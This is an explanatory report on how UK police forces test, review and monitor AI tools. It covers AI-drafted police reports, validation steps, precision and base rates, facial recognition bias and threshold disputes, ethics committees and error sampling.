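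There is only weak evidence that experienced officers are better at judging the output of large language models, which is why Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving them priority access. The officers in the Carnegie Mellon experiment were experienced, and so were the passport officers who did no better than students. The facial examiners did do better, which suggests that specialist skill in the checking task matters more than years in the job. Attitude may also matter. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical about AI were more accurate than people who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. A force can show detectives the mistakes a tool has made before they start using it, which is more practical than choosing detectives by their opinion of AI.

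The last remedy, suggested by Ogbonna and colleagues, is to require officers to do a task without the tool from time to time so that they keep the skill. There is some evidence from medicine that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found that doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel became worse at spotting them without it. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline. It also doesn't show whether occasional unassisted sessions would have prevented the decline, or how many an officer would need.

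### Draft One and the officer's signature

AI-drafted police reports are the best-studied case of human review in policing. In 2024 Axon announced Draft One, which drafts them from body-camera audio.

Axon promoted its report-drafting tool mainly as a way to save time. Its marketing claimed a saving of 82% of report-writing time, according to Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who speaks in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in one department that found no saving. About half of the officers who had used the tool still believed it had saved them time. This is a reason to be careful with trials that rely on user feedback. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), for example, describes "promising" early responses from a pilot of another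 drafting system with 326 police agencies.

Part of the explanation may be that checking takes time. According to the digital rights group EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved by generating them. Officers there also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud, because the software worked only from audio. Ogbonna and colleagues argue that saving little or no time can be a good sign, since it may mean that officers are thinking about what they read, while a large saving may mean that they are not. They are probably right, but a tool that saves no time when used properly needs some other benefit to justify its cost.

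Better reports would be one such benefit. In a later experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, to rate reports without knowing which ones an AI had helped to write. Of the 80 reports, 20 came from Draft One, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation. The supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. They rated those reports lower for accuracy, a difference equivalent to a typical report falling from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time.

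The accuracy result is not conclusive. The overall quality scores showed no difference, and when researchers test several qualities at once, one may come out significant by chance (here p = 0.038). The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to the supervisors, not how accurate they were. The approval rates are more worrying for anyone who relies on a second reader, because the supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that can't process images, yet did not reject more of them. A sergeant who reads a report without watching the video can do little about what the software left out.

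The memory of the officer who was there may not be an independent check on the report. In Fortune (2024), an Oklahoma City police sergeant praised a Draft One report as "100% accurate", although it included a detail he didn't remember hearing, another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car. The detail may well have been right, but he could not have known that from memory, and a wrong colour would have looked just as convincing to him.

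A false detail can also change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which for some of them contained false information. The false information significantly impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Watching the body-worn camera footage and actively looking for errors while reading were both largely effective safeguards.

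The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who fought with the suspect might remember it better. Even so, this is the most direct evidence for any remedy in police work, and it supports checking the draft against the video. It is also a reason for officers to write down what they remember before they see the draft. In the podcast, Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes, outline or dictated account, have the software organise it, and then edit every sentence. He argues that writing is a form of thinking, and that an officer who only reviews a report will probably remember less when the case comes to court a year later. His argument is based on experience, but Spearing and colleagues' results make it more plausible.

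The signature is supposed to make officers take responsibility for the text. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief on the same podcast, fears that an officer will tell a court "the AI wrote that, I signed it". The Federation of American Scientists reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, warned police about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Even an irrelevant mistake like that can damage an officer's credibility, because defence lawyers can bring it up in every later trial.

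A signature doesn't show how well the officer checked. For that, somebody needs to compare the draft with the final report, and EFF (2025) found that Draft One kept no record of which parts the AI had written. California has since changed the rules. The Good Men Project, an online magazine, reports that the governor signed a bill called SB 524 on 10 October 2025, which made California the second state after Utah to require police to disclose AI-drafted reports. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill requires:

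- a notice on each page that AI was used
- the officer's signature, affirming that the facts are true and correct
- retention of the AI's first draft
- an audit trail that shows who used the AI and which recording the report came from

Keeping the first draft is the most useful of these for measuring review. A supervisor can see what the officer changed and spot a report that goes through unchanged in 20 seconds. But the drafts show only the errors that officers caught. To find missed errors, a force still has to plant some or compare finished reports with the video, as police in Boulder, Colorado, tried to do in a monthly audit. The page notice helps defence lawyers more than reviewers because it shows the lawyers where to look.

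A British force could get most of this without a statute. It could require in the contract that the first draft be kept, and have the software withhold the draft until the officer has entered a short account of what happened. The officer would then see the draft as time-stamped points linked to the video.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of government technology at the University of Michigan, thinks badly designed reviews are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool that it would never allow to act alone, promise that a person will check it, and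 then blame that person when something goes wrong.

The PROBabLE Futures researchers found something similar in England and Wales, where they say the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives false assurance. For example, police answer worries about false facial recognition matches by saying that an officer always makes the final decision, but the experiments on face matching suggest that this officer will often be wrong too.

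Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. Federico Iannacci, a management lecturer at the University of Sussex, writes that a vigilant human in every AI loop should be a "non-negotiable safeguard" (Iannacci (2026)). There are decent arguments for this view. Even a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors is worth having when an error could mean a wrongful arrest. People also know things that the tool does not, and participants in the November workshop pointed out that a language model's output may not emphasise what matters to an experienced officer. Spearing and colleagues' experiment shows that at least some weak reviews can be made much stronger.

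The two sides are closer than they seem, because Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the job and that the proposed human oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to examine that evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about what a force may assume without such evidence. Most current rules let it assume that reviewers will catch errors until somebody shows otherwise, whereas Green would require the force to show first that they do.

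He seems to be right about high-risk tools. If a force would not use a domestic abuse tool without human review, it should know roughly what proportion of errors its reviewers catch, because its whole case for the tool depends on that. His test is harder to justify for redaction software, where a force might spend more on proving that its reviewers are good than their mistakes would cost. Applying the test only to tools would also be unfair. Before a force rejects a domestic abuse tool because reviewers miss a third of its errors, it should find out how many errors its officers make without the tool.

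## Testing a tool before it is used

A police force can't work out how many errors will get past its reviewers until it knows how many the tool makes. Suppliers' figures help only a little, because they usually come from data other than the force's own. The tests in the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) are meant to establish a tool's error rate before it affects anyone.

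### The order of the tests

The College's guidance amounts to eight steps:

1. The force completes a risk assessment, an equality impact assessment and a data protection impact assessment, and its lawyers confirm that the tool is lawful.
2. Analysts run a *bias audit* to see whether the tool treats some groups worse than others.
3. The project team and future users check whether they can predict and explain what the tool does.
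4. The information security team tries to break into it.
5. Analysts measure its performance on the force's own data.
6. A few users try a locked version in real working conditions, with no effect on the public.
7. An ethics committee or a similar forum examines the results.
8. The head of information security and the chief constable sign off the deployment.

It makes more sense for the chief constable to see the trial results before signing the decision to deploy, although the College describes the trial last, after the sign-off. The tool's risk tier should determine how thorough each step is. For a complex or risky tool, the College suggests using a university or a research consultancy. It also has a panel of evaluation specialists who will comment on any force's testing plan.

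For the bias audit, an analyst divides the test cases by group and compares the results. The groups should include any that were scarce in the tool's training data, even if they are not minorities in the population. For example, the College says a tool trained on domestic abuse cases might work badly for male victims or female perpetrators.

It is hard to test how well a tool works for small groups. Suppose the data include eight men who were at high risk, and the tool finds six of them. That is 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The force would need more cases, perhaps from neighbouring forces. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI help forces share anonymised or synthetic test data, which would make it easier to get them.

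If the audit finds an unjustified difference, the force may not be able to correct it, because buyers of off-the-shelf software often have no access to the model. The force can still restrict how it uses the tool or decide not to buy it, which is a good reason to run the audit before signing a long contract.

In a simple test of explainability, a team could take 20 old domestic abuse reports, guess how the tool will grade each one, and compare the guesses with the tool's grades. If experienced officers keep guessing wrong and can't see why, they will also struggle to notice the tool's mistakes. The College of Policing warns that more accurate tools are often harder to explain, and wants forces to record any trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

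The security test can include *red-teaming*, in which testers attack the system as a hacker would. This tests the force's response as well as the software. Before starting, the force should ask the supplier how much penetration testing it has already done and how it controls changes between versions. The College of Policing recommends asking both questions during procurement.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

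For tools that predict, classify or search, the College of Policing wants forces to measure precision and recall. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true. The College's *Appendix 1* gives the example of a tool that predicts which postcodes burglars will target. Its recall falls when burglars target a postcode it did not flag, and its precision falls when it flags a postcode they do not target.

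Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of examined cases that are true cases. Suppose a triage tool grades 10,000 domestic abuse reports, of which 100 are truly high risk, a base rate of 1%. The tool has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports.

| | Truly high risk | Not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
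| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, so precision is about 15%. Ordinary reports outnumber high-risk ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on ordinary reports produces most of the alerts.

*Accuracy*, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, gives a very different impression. The tool is right about 90 high-risk reports and 9,405 others, so it is about 95% accurate. A tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate but miss every victim in danger. The College therefore tells forces not to use accuracy for these tools, especially where events are rare and missing one could be disastrous.

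The tool can still be useful with a precision of 15%. A flagged report is about 15 times as likely to be high risk as one picked at random, so the flags would sensibly help officers decide which reports to read first. They would be a very poor basis for an arrest, because 85% of flagged reports would not be high risk.

The base rate is also the strongest reason for the College's rule that forces test every machine-learning tool on their own data. Suppose the supplier tested the same tool on 10,000 reports, half of them high risk. With the same recall and 5% error rate, the tool would flag 4,500 reports correctly and 250 wrongly, a precision of 95%. The supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though 85% of the force's alerts would be wrong.

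A force also has to decide which past cases were truly high risk, and its records may be misleading. If officers visited a woman and prevented an assault, her report may look like a false alarm in the data. A test that counts only later assaults would then count the tool's flag as an error. Having experienced officers separately grade a sample of old reports would help, although they will make some mistakes too.

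### Weighing one error against the other

Most of these tools produce a score, and the force or supplier chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the tool raises an alert. Raising the threshold usually means fewer false alerts and more missed cases. For the triage tool, the choice might look like this:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk reports found | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
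| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |

The lower threshold finds 20 more victims but also produces 396 more false alerts, or about 20 for each extra victim. If every alert led to a two-hour visit, officers would spend about 40 hours on unnecessary visits for each extra victim found. Many forces would accept this if they had enough officers, but nobody should accept that many false alerts if every alert led to an arrest.

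The College asks forces to weigh the harms of false positives and false negatives. It expects forces to tolerate very few false negatives that put someone at risk of death or serious harm. But a force can tolerate more false positives if each one only means delivering anti-burglary leaflets to an extra postcode.

If missing a case is *k* times as bad as a false alert, the force should flag any case whose chance of being a true one is above 1/(*k* + 1). This cut-off is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 2% when a miss is 49 times as bad. The formula works only if the tool's scores correspond to real probabilities, which the force has to check. Nobody can measure *k* precisely, but if the project team writes down its value, the ethics committee can challenge a specific number.

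### Testing generated text

A summary or a draft statement is harder to mark because two good versions may share few words. The College lists several qualities to measure, including relevance, fluency, coherence and *groundedness*, which is how well the text agrees with its source. Groundedness matters most in policing. The force should also check that the tool doesn't produce hateful or other harmful content, particularly if the public will use it.

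Testing for groundedness mostly catches invented facts. A grounded summary can still leave out a crucial fact, so before reading a summary, testers should list the facts it must contain. Fluency needs the least attention, because readers are less likely to doubt a wrong summary when it is well written.

The College recommends comparing the tool with a person who does the same job. For a tool that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, a force would give the same transcripts to the tool and to an officer who routinely writes such statements. An expert would then see both versions in random order and choose the better one. The transcripts should cover the range of subjects and difficulty that the tool will handle, and the force should run the tool several times on each transcript because its output may vary.

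The tool is judged against the force's current practice, and the College says it isn't looking for perfection. That comparison is fair, but the expert's preference is a weak measure by itself. Police supervisors have approved AI-assisted reports as often as ordinary ones, even though they rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate. The expert should therefore check both versions against the source and count the errors in each before choosing.

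For transcripts, the usual measure is *word error rate*. A tester counts the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divides by the number of words in a careful human transcript. This makes products easy to compare, but every word counts equally. In an interview of 5,000 words, leaving out 250 "ums" gives an error rate of 5%. Leaving out a single "not" adds only 0.02%, though it can do far more harm. The rate is also a poor measure when several people talk at once, because attributing a remark to the wrong speaker counts as a set of ordinary word errors.

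Ogbonna and colleagues explain that automatic scores for other kinds of text have a similar weakness. BLEU, used for translation, measures how closely the output matches a reference text. ROUGE measures how much of a reference summary the output captures. "He did hit him" shares four of the five words in "he did not hit him", so it can score well on overlap despite meaning the opposite. BERTScore compares meaning instead of wording, but it doesn't measure how an error would affect a case.

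Their workshop proposed weighting errors by harm. The example below uses invented weights and error counts for two transcription tools tested on the same 10,000 words. Each error affects one word.

| Error | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "um" or repeated word | 1 | 400 | 150 |
| Wrong name, place or number | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Reversed meaning | 200 | 1 | 8 |
| Word error rate | | 4.1% | 1.7% |
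| Weighted total | | 800 | 1,990 |

Tool B has a much lower word error rate, but its weighted total is about two and a half times as high. The exact totals depend on the chosen weights, so a force should look at the counts too. It might reasonably reject Tool B for its eight reversed meanings alone. Prosecutors and defence lawyers would be good choices to set the weights, because they know which mistakes can change the outcome of a case.

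A test can also be too easy. Workshop participants warned that clean or synthetic recordings hide the problems caused by regional accents, shouting, whispering and background noise. They also worried that evaluators might sabotage a test to protect their jobs, which is one reason to include people from outside the force. A project team that has already announced how much time its tool will save is probably just as tempted to skew the test in the tool's favour. Ogbonna and colleagues want forces to define success at the start, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the results.

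### How facial recognition performed

The software that searches the Police National Database has had the most detailed public test of any British police tool. Officers submit an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and the software, made by Cognitec, compares it with about 19 million custody photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, taken in 2022 for an earlier test of different software. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 faces and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

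That near-perfect result leaves out the searches for people who aren't in the database. Without a threshold, the software always returns the nearest faces it has, and every one of them is wrong. A threshold removes weak matches, at the cost of some correct ones:

| Threshold | Wrong person returned when the right one is absent | Correct person returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
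| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The averages conceal large differences between groups:

| Group | Wrong person returned at 0.80 | Wrong person returned at 0.70 | Correct person returned at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
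| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else almost 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. An audit that looked only at ethnicity would have reported 5.5% for Black people as a whole and missed the higher rate for Black women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

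A false match can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph only resembles the person in the CCTV image. Most of the wrong candidates came from the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so this risk falls mainly on people who look like those the police search for.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people who were in the database. No threshold in the tables gives all the groups equal rates of both false matches and missed matches. At 0.85, the differences in false matches were too small to be statistically significant, and the software still found the right person in more than 97% of searches, so 0.85 looks like the best compromise on these images.

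The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. Police images are often worse, and a blurred CCTV image tends to produce a lower score even when it shows the right person. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory didn't test the officers who check the results.

Many forces use different software for live facial recognition. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory's 2023 test of a system made by the Japanese company NEC found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 6,000 would trigger a false match. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts at that setting in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%, even though very few passers-by are on a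 watchlist. A low base rate is much less of a problem when the tool almost never flags the wrong person.

### The dispute over the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that police had known about the bias in the national database search since September 2024, when the laboratory's early findings reached police chiefs. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

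The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later confirmed that the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

NPCC documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The NPCC's lead for the database told the press that the decision to go back to the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, DESIblitz reports. The police also reissued training and guidance so that officers would check the results properly.

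The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost matches would have identified an offender and how many would have pointed to the wrong person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, but on poor CCTV images it could easily lose far more. The forces could have found out by running a few hundred old searches at both thresholds and counting how many of the lost matches investigators had later confirmed. Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

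The case for the lower threshold therefore rested heavily on the officers who check the matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained operator and then an investigator must review each match, and that they must always look for corroboration. But experiments on face matching give little reason to trust the first two checks, and the inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that investigators sometimes skipped the corroboration. Some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they needed it, according to its report *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. A match doesn't count as evidence of identification, but about a third of database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

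Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. That is a little unfair to the police, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the police chose the more biased setting without good evidence of how many offenders the other would miss, and they relied on a safeguard whose success nobody had measured.

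Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would say which threshold forces now use. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. Based on the laboratory's figures, this implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

It is still unclear whether the bias has led to wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but the inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether there had been any. Counting known wrongful arrests would also miss people the police questioned and released.

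### The replacement software

Part of the problem was outdated software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was already available, and Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The supplier's claim needs independent evidence, but it shows why a test result applies only to the version tested.

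The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' photographs. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale), the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent, so the results did not differ between groups.

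Outside that range, some differences returned. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people and 92.5% of Black people. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which is true only within that range. If forces could change the threshold when they had too few leads, as they effectively did in 2024, the finding might no longer apply.

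A perfect score may also mean that the test was too easy to reveal the software's weaknesses. Zero errors in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,300, and the uncertainty is greater still because the searches involved only 401 people. The Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026. The inspectorate has since recommended that the new national system be in place by December 2027, so the old software's threshold could matter for some time.

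### A trial with no effect on the public

Before a trial, the force has to *lock* the tool so that it can't keep learning or changing. Otherwise the version that passes may not be the one that officers later use. Developers can improve a separate copy, but they have to test and lock that copy before it is used on live data.

The College also says that the trial's outputs must not affect members of the public. For domestic abuse triage, the force could have the tool score each new report but hide the score from officers, who would grade reports as usual. Analysts would then compare the scores with the officers' grades. Showing officers the score and asking them to ignore it would work less well, because they would find it hard to forget.

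But a trial with hidden scores can't show how officers respond to them, which matters a great deal when the force depends on officers to catch errors. A second trial could show officers the scores for closed cases, including some scores known to be wrong. Officers would see scores for live reports only after that trial, starting with a small group whose decisions a supervisor checks.

Ogbonna and colleagues recommend starting with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before moving on to sexual offences. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but a good result on shoplifting statements is little evidence of how the software will handle a distressed victim who whispers or stops mid-sentence. The force would need to test the software again before extending it to sexual offences.

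Some workshop participants wanted forces to ask for consent before using people's data in a live trial. But a victim in distress may be unable to consent freely, and anyone who consents can later withdraw their consent. A force may therefore need another legal basis, such as necessity for its policing functions. It should still tell people clearly that it is testing AI on their data.

### What an ethics committee adds

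The College wants the ethics committee for a high-risk tool to include academics in subjects such as law and computer science, people with policing backgrounds and representatives of the PCC's office. It also wants the committee to reflect the area's communities as far as possible. The national Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group can review high-risk tools of national significance.

The model for this is the data ethics committee that West Midlands Police and the police and crime commissioner have had since 2019. It meets at least every three months and publishes most of its papers. A tracker lists the committee's questions and recommendations on each project so that members can follow them up later. The committee has no budget or powers of its own.

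In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues studied the committee through 26 interviews, its documents and a technical review of some projects. They concluded that a diverse, independent committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, and can improve officers' understanding of the legal and scientific problems. To do this, they said, the committee needs a clear role, a proper secretariat, visible support from the chief constable and the PCC, genuine community representation, and time for members to understand the technology.

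Another condition is that operational officers explain to the committee how they will use the output, because a data scientist can describe a model's recall without knowing whether a high score leads to a phone call or a raid. Members can then judge the benefits to public safety and the risks to people's rights in the same discussion. The researchers warn forces not to expect clear-cut answers.

Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee. The findings are detailed and not especially flattering, but someone with less of a stake in the committee should repeat the study. Interviews and minutes can show how advice changed a project, but they are weaker evidence of whether the finished tool harmed fewer people.

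A committee can only examine what the force shows it. Ministers learned of the bias in the national database search in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it more than a year later despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, as it complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A force could avoid repeating this by giving its committee the full test results, including those for each group, and reporting any later change to the threshold.

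A useful record of the sign-off would therefore state the product's name and version, the threshold, the permitted use, the precision and recall on the force's data, the groups for which the tool did worst, and any groups with too few cases to judge how well it did. It would also give the committee's advice and the chief constable's reasons for following or rejecting it. If the supplier changes the version or the force changes the threshold, the chief constable's approval does not cover the change, and the force should repeat the relevant tests before using the changed tool.

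## Checking quality while the tool is in use

Tests before deployment show how one version of a tool performed on one set of cases. Matt Bland, writing for the Society of Evidence Based Policing, warns that the reassurance from a pilot "has a shelf life". A police force therefore has to keep measuring how well both the tool and the people who review its output perform.

### Why a tool that passed can later fail

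*Drift* is a fall in a tool's performance because conditions have changed since it was built. In *data drift*, the tool's inputs change. For example, a force might start interviewing more suspects by video link. Transcription software that passed its tests on clear recordings from interview rooms would then have to process compressed sound with dropped words.

*Concept drift* occurs when the material looks the same but the right answer has changed. A domestic abuse triage tool may have learned from old cases that the danger falls once a couple live apart. If abusers increasingly use phones to track former partners, "he has moved out" is no longer reassuring. Concept drift is harder to notice than data drift because the reports look normal, and the force may learn of it only from later assaults.

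When officers prevent an assault, the tool's warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Retraining the tool on recent cases could therefore make it rank similar victims lower. To avoid this, the force needs to record who received a visit and account for those visits when retraining the tool.

Suppliers also change their products. A supplier could replace the language model behind a summariser without changing anything on the officer's screen, though forces are likely to notice a change as big as the new national face-search algorithm, which the Home Office expects to be available to them from next year. Ordinary software can also acquire AI features, so an officer who looks something up as she did two years ago may now be reading a language model's answer. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* gives the examples of Google's AI-generated overviews and the Copilot features in Microsoft's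 Edge browser.

A tool can also do worse with new users. According to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, PoliceAI will pilot tools in up to 10 forces to help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence, and all forces are due to get them in 2027. Officers in a pilot probably get more training and attention than the thousands who come after them, so the later users may check the output less well even if the software stays the same.

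New uses of a tool can be the most damaging. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the civil liberties group Liberty, describes allegations that a Derbyshire detective told a chatbot to maximise the impact of victims' statements and to write briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. If the allegations are true, the chatbot did what the detective asked, so measuring its accuracy would not have exposed the problem, and somebody would have had to read the prompts to find it.

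Without regular checks, it is hard to tell afterwards what went wrong. Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police built models that gave risk scores to adults and children. Cardoso reports that two of these models were shut down after years of use because their scores were inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". The scores may have become less accurate over time, or they may have been inaccurate from the start. The force had an ethics group to review such tools, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had not met, on the grounds that no model had raised potential ethical issues.

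### The monitoring cycle

The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* tells forces to set thresholds for each tool. This report calls such a threshold a *trigger*, meaning a preset value of a measure that obliges the force to act. When a tool crosses a trigger, the force should have people review it, then retest and retrain it, and refer it back to the ethics committee. The force should also retest every tool at regular intervals, even if it has not crossed a trigger, and should test riskier tools more often and more thoroughly. The guidance gives no numbers for the triggers or the intervals.

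In practice, monitoring is a cycle of five steps:

1. Log every output, the version of the tool that produced it and every change a reviewer makes.
2. Draw a sample of the outputs at random.
3. Have someone who did not do the original review mark the sample against its source.
4. Compare the results with the triggers.
5. Act on any breach, and record the decision and the reasons for it.

Before buying an AI tool, a force should insist that the contract gives it access to the drafts and logs it will need to check quality. Bland notes that AI systems leave a detailed trail of outputs, corrections and errors, but that the supplier may own it. Some products, such as Draft One, keep no record of what the AI wrote.

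For interview transcription, the marker could type up a short extract from the recording without seeing anyone else's version. Comparing this with the software's draft and the officer's final text shows how many errors the software made, how many the officer corrected and how many the officer added. If the drafts contained 40 errors and the officers corrected 30 but introduced 2, their detection rate was 75% and the final texts contain 12 errors. Planting errors in the drafts is a less laborious way to measure the detection rate, but this comparison measures it on errors the software actually made.

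The last step, recording the decision, is easy to neglect when the force decides to do nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes right, for example if one broken microphone caused a month of bad results. But without a record, nobody can tell whether the force considered the warning or ignored it.

### How many outputs to check

If a share *p* of a tool's outputs contain an error, the chance that one output is right is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* outputs are all right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

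> chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate | Outputs to check for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of outputs a force needs to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Conversely, a force that finds no errors in 300 outputs can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But if the force transcribes 6,000 interviews a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 60 faulty transcripts.

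The formula assumes that the sample is random, that errors occur independently and that the marker notices every error. If the marker notices only 80% of them, the force needs to mark 373 outputs instead of 299 when the error rate is 1%. Errors also tend to cluster, for instance in recordings from one echoing interview room, so marking ten minutes from each of six interviews is usually more informative than marking a whole hour from one.

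Random sampling is almost useless for finding rare, grave errors. In the earlier example, redaction software left an address that was dangerous to disclose readable in one file in 10,000, and the force redacted 12,000 files a year. The force would have to check about 30,000 files, which is two and a half years of output, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. A quarterly check of 150 files would have about a 1.5% chance of including one. The force could truthfully report that it had found no serious errors, but that would be almost no evidence that victims' addresses were safe.

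When serious errors are too rare to measure directly, a police force can count more common errors of the same kind. If redaction software starts leaving ordinary street names readable twice as often, it is probably also missing more of the addresses that could put someone in danger.

A force can also take more of the sample from cases where an error would do the most harm. If 50 of a month's 500 interview transcripts concern serious offences, a random sample of 60 will include about six of them. The force could instead check 40 of the serious cases and 20 of the others. It would then be much more likely to find a mistake that could convict the wrong person or collapse a rape case, and to find it in time to correct the transcript.

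When the force works out the overall error rate from a weighted sample, it should correct for the weighting. Suppose the marker finds errors in 4 of the 40 serious cases (10%) and 1 of the 20 others (5%). The raw rate is 5 out of 60, or 8.3%. But serious cases are only a tenth of the work, so the best estimate for all transcripts is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.5%. A force that used raw rates could mistake a change in its sampling for drift. The force should also keep some ordinary cases in the sample, or it won't notice errors in them.

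### Signs of weak review

Marking a sample is the best way to find out whether officers are reviewing properly, but it is slow. The logs can give earlier but less reliable signs.

The simplest measure is the rejection rate or, for transcripts, the share that officers change. If one team changes 12% of its transcripts and another changes 1%, the second team may be approving them unread, or it may handle mostly "no comment" interviews, which are hard to get wrong. A falling rate could likewise mean that officers are checking less carefully or that the software has improved. Even officers who change many transcripts may be tidying up grammar while missing a reversed meaning. To find out how well officers are checking, a supervisor has to compare some transcripts from each team with the recordings.

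Time per item is most useful when a full check has a minimum possible time. An officer who approves a 40-minute interview after three minutes has not listened to it all. Longer times are harder to interpret, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages are also misleading, since one file left open can raise the average enough to hide a dozen that nobody read. Once officers know that managers are timing them, some will let the recording play without listening to it.

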